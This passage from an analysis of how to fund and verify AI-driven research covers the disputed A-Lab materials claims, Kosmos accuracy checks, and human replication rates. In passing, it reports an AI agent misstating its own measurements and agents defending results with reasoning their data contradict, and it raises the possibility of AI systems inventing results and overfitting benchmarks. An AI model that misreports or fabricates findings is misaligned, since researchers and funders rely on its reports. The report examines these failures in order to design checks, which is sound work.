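Funders outside the United States face the same difficulty. In 2023, Canada's government awarded about C$200 million to the Acceleration Consortium, a network of self-driving laboratories led by the University of Toronto. Nobody could have listed the consortium's future experiments in the application, so the funder had to judge the programme and leave later choices to the people running it. Funders should ask applicants about any software that selects experiments. The European Commission suggests that they ask about generative AI, but that would miss many self-driving laboratories and the Brookhaven beamlines,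 where the agents choose measurements with other statistical methods.

### Why one threshold cannot do both jobs

Cost is a poor guide to danger. A month on a large telescope is expensive but doesn't threaten the public, while a student could grow a dangerous microbe with a few hundred dollars of supplies. A committee that added a cost score to a hazard score might approve the microbe experiment because its low cost kept the total down.

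The two thresholds also protect different people. If a campaign wastes money, the funder bears most of the loss and can reasonably decide how much to risk. The funder has no right to make that decision for people who might catch a disease. Similarly, under the Department of Energy's order, offices with a good record on cost and schedule can win exemptions from parts of the order, but not from its nuclear safety requirements.

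Automation will make cost an even worse guide to hazard. At Ginkgo's lowest price of $39 a run, $500,000 would buy about 12,800 runs. If each run had a 1-in-250,000 chance of a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident would be about 5 percent. If the price fell to $3.90, the same budget would buy about 128,000 runs, and the chance would be about 40 percent.

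## How often do AI-driven results fail, and does replication catch it?

A replication rule is most useful if AI-driven results are often wrong and a second experiment would expose the mistakes. Outside chemists found the best-documented failure so far, at the A-Lab in Berkeley, by reanalyzing the published measurements, without repeating any experiments.

### Forty-one compounds in 17 days

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, Nature, November 2023) reported that in 17 days the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 novel compounds it attempted.

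The targets came from databases of compounds that computer models predict to be stable. For each one, software trained on published recipes chose the starting powders and an oven temperature. Robots mixed the powders, baked them for four hours, ground the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays at particular angles, and the resulting pattern of peaks can help identify the crystal.

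Software then identified the product from its pattern and checked the result with automated Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. If the target made up half of the product or less, the system tried another recipe. The same system therefore made each material and determined whether the synthesis had succeeded.

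### What the critics found

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon wrote on X that the paper had "very serious problems", according to Chemistry World (2024). Leslie Schoop of Princeton University contacted him, and their groups re-examined all 43 claimed products (the 41, plus two that the A-Lab team had made with some human help). They concluded that none was new (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*).

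The critics worked from published graphs. Their software had trouble picking out the dots that marked the measurements, so they reconstructed the measurements by adding the plotted differences between the measurements and the fitted curve back to the curve. They concede this lowered the quality of the data and don't claim their own fits are definitive.

The original paper counted 36 of the 43 products as full successes. The critics found at least one problem with 35 of them:

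| Problem | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit was too poor to show what the sample contained | 18 |
| The crystal structure used in the fit was not the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms had the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

The most common problem is mistaking a known disordered material for a new ordered one. In a crystal that contains magnesium and nickel, for example, the two metals can alternate in a fixed pattern (ordered) or occupy the same positions at random (disordered). The database behind the A-Lab's targets contained only ordered structures, because disordered ones are much harder to calculate. Software that searches it for stable compounds missing from the experimental records can therefore list an ordered version of a known disordered material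 as a new compound.

If the atoms in one target, an oxide of magnesium and nickel, were ordered, the measured pattern would have an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but that peak is absent. Five other products were probably lead and antimony oxides that chemists had described in the 1980s.

### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with more data, which he argued confirmed the syntheses. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but wrote that the aim was "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". That is a reasonable defence of the project, but it doesn't justify calling the materials novel.

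Nature published a correction in 2026, more than two years after the paper. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain in *Author Correction* that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The title now has "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

The team also refitted the diffraction patterns by hand, and outside reviewers checked this work. It removed one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake, which left 57 targets and 40 reported successes. The new analysis confirmed 36 of the 40 and found the other four inconclusive. The success rate fell from 71 percent to 63 percent. (These are not the same 36 products that the critics counted as full successes. The critics' 36 included the two made with human help and left out seven with low yields.)

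In the correction, the researchers concede the point about novelty but mostly stand by the syntheses. Part of the remaining gap comes from how success is defined. The corrected article, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023), counts a product as a success whether its atoms are ordered or partly disordered, so the critics' most common objection no longer affects the count. It also counts samples that contain prominent by-products.

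The dispute over the poor fits is about what was in the samples. The team's reanalysis probably deserves more weight, because it used the original data while the critics had only graphs. But the team was checking its own work, and two years of public criticism had given it good reason to look harder than it did the first time.

The old claim of 41 novel compounds from 58 targets also still appears in a summary line on the copy of the corrected article in PubMed Central, a public archive.

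### Would repeating the syntheses have helped?

A second laboratory that mixed the same powders and baked them at the same temperature would probably have got nearly the same product and pattern. If it had used the A-Lab's software to read the pattern, it would have repeated the misidentification and reported a successful replication.

A second laboratory with an experienced chemist might well have caught the errors, but only because of the chemist's expertise. Susan Latturner, a specialist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that for now "a knowledgeable human is needed" to work out what such a system has made. That person can start from the existing data for a fraction of the price of a new experiment. Checking the claim of novelty required only a careful search of earlier work.

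More careful reanalysis won't identify the four inconclusive products, because their patterns overlap with those of other known compounds. X-rays also barely distinguish tin from antimony, whose atoms have almost the same number of electrons. Resolving such cases takes a different kind of measurement, on either the original sample or a new one. Reanalysis also depends on the data being genuine and the bottles being correctly labeled.

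The case therefore supports outside checking but not a rule that always requires a new experiment. It would make more sense to require the raw data first, so that critics do not have to trace dots on a graph as they did here. A specialist could then read the data and search for earlier reports before anyone pays for new experiments on whatever remains in doubt.

Correcting one paper did not fix the weakness elsewhere. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, reports a similar failure in MatterGen, a Microsoft system that proposes new materials. Juelsholt argues that the system's showcase, a supposedly novel compound of tantalum and chromium, was already in its training data.

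This kind of checking gets harder to keep up as laboratories get faster. At its 2023 pace, the A-Lab would produce about 770 claimed successful syntheses a year. If each took a specialist two hours to check, all of them would take about 1,540 hours, most of a working year. Scientific American reports that the laboratory now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. Specialists may soon have to check a random sample and examine the rest only if the sample contains many errors.

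### Kosmos and its 102 statements

One of the more careful measurements of an AI system's accuracy concerns Kosmos, made by Edison Scientific. A user gives Kosmos a dataset and a question, and it works for up to 12 hours, analysing the data, searching the literature and writing reports.

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to check them. The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had relied on. A statement passed if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. The paper gives percentages, from which the counts follow:

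| Kind of statement | Passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Finding from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All statements | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Interpretations were the least accurate type of statement, and they are usually what people act on. The experts checked only 19 of them, so the true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 77 percent. On average, seven of the roughly 34 statements checked in each report were false.

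The company chose the three reports as "representative", which is weaker than drawing them at random. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) warns that developers' expectations may influence which measures and successful cases they choose when they evaluate their own systems. However, the experts did not know the original code, which is a strength because it kept them from simply following Kosmos's reasoning.

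Most of this was reproduction rather than replication. In one test, Kosmos analysed unpublished measurements from the brains of 17 mice, some of them cooled to about 22°C, and reached the same main conclusion as the scientists who collected the data. Its estimates for the 15 most affected molecules matched theirs almost perfectly. But both analyses used the same measurements, so a mislabelled sample would have distorted both.

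Kosmos also tried to rule out that the cooled brains were making certain molecules from scratch. But the data showed only how much of each molecule was present at one moment, not how fast the brain was making it. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Rerunning the code would not have revealed it, because the calculation was correct.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In *Position*, Eulig (2026) tested whether AI agents understand their own results. He gave them a simulated light detector buried in ice and asked whether the arrival times of light could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons. One good method is to measure the share of light that arrives within about a billionth of a second of the first flash.

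He ran the test 28 times, 20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with two other models. In seven runs, the agent reached a result that looked right but defended it with reasoning that its own data contradicted or that failed under other conditions. Opus 4.6 succeeded in all five runs where it had the correct formula, but when it had only the question, it never found a timing method that worked at every distance tested.

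Three of those five open-ended runs made the same mistake. The agents measured the share of light arriving in the first fifth or quarter of each event's own duration. This worked well with the detector 10 metres from the particle's path, where the share was 92 percent for electrons and 69 percent for muons, but at 25 metres it was 51 percent for both.

An exact repeat at 10 metres would have confirmed the result. Eulig instead proposes repeating the test under different conditions and recalculating the correct measure where someone knows it. Together, the two checks flagged all seven cases. The same mistake appeared three times, which is also a reason not to treat another run of the same model as an independent check.

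The rate comes from one simulated problem, and a single author classified the results. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the rate may be lower now.

### Scores that measure something else

Many published figures for AI research systems can be mistaken for replication rates. According to Eulig, an outside evaluation in 2025 found that 42 percent of the experiments run by the first version of Sakana AI's AI Scientist failed. That figure does not involve retesting the experiments that succeeded. A failed run is also less dangerous than a false finding, because someone will usually notice the failure.

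*MLReplicate* (2026) compares papers written by several AI research systems. No system's papers averaged above 2 out of 4 in an automated review. A paper may score low because it is thin or badly argued, even if its main result is true.

In *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026), ten experts rated five AI-written papers and 15 human-written ones without knowing which were which. One of the five qualities they scored was "reproducibility", meaning whether the paper described its methods in enough detail, which they could judge without repeating an experiment.

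Researchers have run laboratory tests on some ideas from Robin, a system for finding treatments, and Google's Co-Scientist, which proposes and ranks biomedical hypotheses. Li treats such results as support for particular candidates under the reported conditions, not as proof of a working therapy. The results also don't show how often the systems' ideas fail, because researchers test the candidates that look best. Li notes that the published case reports on GPT-5 also describe chosen examples rather than systematic samples.

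### How often human findings hold up

Scientists working without AI also publish many results that others can't repeat. In 2012, the drug company Amgen reported that its scientists had confirmed only six of 53 landmark cancer studies. It did not identify most of the studies, so outsiders couldn't check its work.

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which finished in 2021, was much more open. It set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers but managed only 50 experiments from 23 papers, partly because the original papers left out so much detail. The typical effect was 85 percent smaller in the replications. Forty-six percent of the effects passed more of the project's tests of agreement than they failed.

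The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative reported its results in 2025. Dozens of laboratories repeated experiments from Brazilian biomedical papers that used three common methods. Of the 47 experiments with valid repeats, between 15 and 45 percent replicated, depending on which of five definitions of success the project applied.

SCORE, a US project on the social and behavioural sciences, measured both reproduction and replication. When its analysts could get the original data, they reproduced about half of the papers' results precisely and about three-quarters at least approximately. Other teams collected new data to test 164 papers and replicated about half of them.

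### Why the rates cannot be compared

Kosmos's 79 percent and Brazil's 15 to 45 percent measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that AI is more reliable.

| Evidence | What people checked | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos | 102 statements from three reports | An expert found support, often in the same data | 79% |
| A-Lab, after correction | 57 target compounds | The target was present in the sample | 63% |
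| Eulig | 15 runs on one problem, without the formula supplied as the answer | The agent chose a timing method that worked at every distance tested | 20% |
| Brazilian initiative | 47 biomedical experiments | A new experiment agreed with the old one | 15–45% |
| SCORE, reproduction | Papers with available data | The same data gave precisely the same result | About 50% |
| SCORE, replication | 164 papers | New data supported the claim | About 50% |

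Estimates of how well the A-Lab works vary widely depending on what is measured. It made 63 percent of its targets. Its team confirmed 36 of the 40 successes the system had reported (90 percent), a measure of how accurate its reports were. The critics found fault with all but one of the 36 successes they examined, which leaves 3 percent, and they considered none of the products new.

SCORE's reproduction figures are the closest match to Kosmos's 85.5 percent for data analysis, because both come from people reanalysing existing data. But a paper usually rests on several statements. If a conclusion depended on four, each with an independent 85.5 percent chance of being right, all four would be right only 53 percent of the time. By that estimate, Kosmos looks about as reliable as the human papers, though the fields differ and the errors in a report are unlikely to be independent.

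The samples also differ. The cancer project chose influential papers, which may have reported unusually large effects. Edison Scientific chose reports from its own product. The papers by human researchers in SCORE were years old, while an AI system may have changed by the time anyone publishes its error rate.

### Matching the check to the failure

A replication rate also lumps together failures that need different remedies.

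| Kind of failure | Check most likely to find it | Would an exact repeat find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or misreported analysis | Rerun the code and compare the text with the logs | Often, but at a higher price |
| A "new" result that is already known | A specialist's search of papers and databases | No |
| Overfitting to a benchmark | Test on data the system has never used | No |
| Instrument error | Measure a known standard, or use another instrument | Not on the same instrument |
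| Misread data | An outside reading of the raw data, then a different measurement | Not with the same analysis |
| A claim that goes beyond the tested conditions | Repeat the test under other conditions | No |
| A true effect confined to one laboratory | Independent replication elsewhere | Only in another laboratory |

Misreported analysis can be quick to catch. In one of Eulig's runs, the agent reported that light from muons had a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, but its own data gave 6.73. Anyone who compared the two could have found the contradiction in minutes. Invented measurements are harder to catch, because an AI system that makes up a result could also make up a matching table. The checker needs the original files from the instrument, stored where the system can't edit them.

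A system overfits when it tries so many variations on one test that it finds a method suited to the quirks of that test. *AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes some sensible precautions. A team of AI agents ran machine-learning experiments in biology, and for most of the tasks an outside program hid the correct test answers from the agents. When an improvement was small enough to be noise, the agents had to confirm it with a second run from a different random starting point.

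Gao and colleagues also tested whether one method the agents discovered would work as well on other tasks. It had improved predictions for one protein-binding task by 12.5 percent over the previous best. When they applied it unchanged to all 217 tasks in the collection, the average improvement was 6.5 percent. Some of the difference may be due to overfitting, and some to the other tasks being harder to improve. Either way, someone who plans to use the method on a new protein should expect something closer to 6.5 percent.

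Instrument error also occurs in laboratories without AI, and the usual remedy of measuring a known standard still works. A self-driving laboratory could measure one on every plate and stop when the reading drifts. This check would not help if the instrument worked properly but the software misread its output, as happened at the A-Lab.

Effects confined to one laboratory are the strongest reason to pay for independent replication, because reading a study's records cannot reveal them. In 1999, the neuroscientist John Crabbe and colleagues tested the same strains of mice in three laboratories. They used the same equipment and procedures and started at the same time of day, but some of the behavioural results differed. Each laboratory's records would have looked sound, and an AI system trained on one laboratory's results could have learned a pattern that existed only there.

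Running the cheap checks first would also save money on replication. Suppose an AI system reports 100 findings, 40 of them false, and rerunning code and reading raw data exposes half of the false ones. Other laboratories would then have to repeat 80 findings instead of 100. NIH has paid roughly $50,000 for a replication, so avoiding 20 at that price would save about $1 million, minus the cost of the checks.

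### Do automated protocols make replication cheaper?

The cancer project shows that automation could help replication most by recording experimental details. The team could not design any of its 193 planned replications from the published paper alone, so it had to ask the original scientists for missing details. Many gave little or no help. A self-driving laboratory records its instructions as it works, so its operators can share the exact quantities, times and temperatures.

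Repeating a run can also be quick. The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day. At that rate, it could make each of its 36 confirmed compounds three more times in just over five days.

Moving the work to another laboratory is much harder. The A-Lab is custom-built, and its team designed some of the equipment, so another laboratory can't just load the same file. Equipment faults also needed a person's attention about 3.9 percent of the time over a year and a half. The second team may need to know about anything done by hand, such as freeing a stuck sample or refilling a powder. The saving will therefore be largest where several laboratories already have the same machines, as in a network of cloud laboratories.

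Those laboratories are also the most likely to copy an error exactly, because they can share instruction files and analysis software. King expects AI scientists to make research more reproducible but warns that they could also "automate error". Both could happen at once, because robots that all make the same mistake would reproduce the same wrong result.

Laboratories can use cheap repetition to reduce this problem. A robot could run four copies of an experiment on different days, with ingredients from different suppliers, instead of running four identical copies on one plate. The results would look less consistent, but an effect that survived would be more likely to hold elsewhere. People would still need to vary the analysis separately.

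### The missing comparison

None of these studies shows whether AI-driven findings fail more often than human ones. To find out, researchers would need to draw a random sample of each and repeat them all under one protocol, with the same definition of success and the same chance of detecting a true effect. The people repeating the experiments should not know which findings came from AI.

The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose half of human findings replicate and only 35 percent of AI-driven ones do. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need to try to replicate about 170 findings of each kind. At $50,000 each, the 340 replications would cost $17 million, about a tenth of the budget NIH has proposed for its replication programme. Detecting a gap of 10 percentage points instead of 15 would take about 390 findings of each kind and cost $39 million.

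Drawing a fair sample would be the difficult part, because published AI results are mostly the ones that developers wanted people to see. The sample should come from complete logs, including claims that nobody publicised. Such logs are easier to compile for AI systems than for human laboratories, where teams rarely record every idea they tried and dropped.

The findings would also have to be similar in kind, because unlikely hypotheses produce more false positives however careful the work. Researchers could give the same questions to AI-driven and human-led teams and try to replicate the main findings of both. That would cost more, because the original research would also need funding, but it would separate the reliability of the method from the difficulty of the questions.
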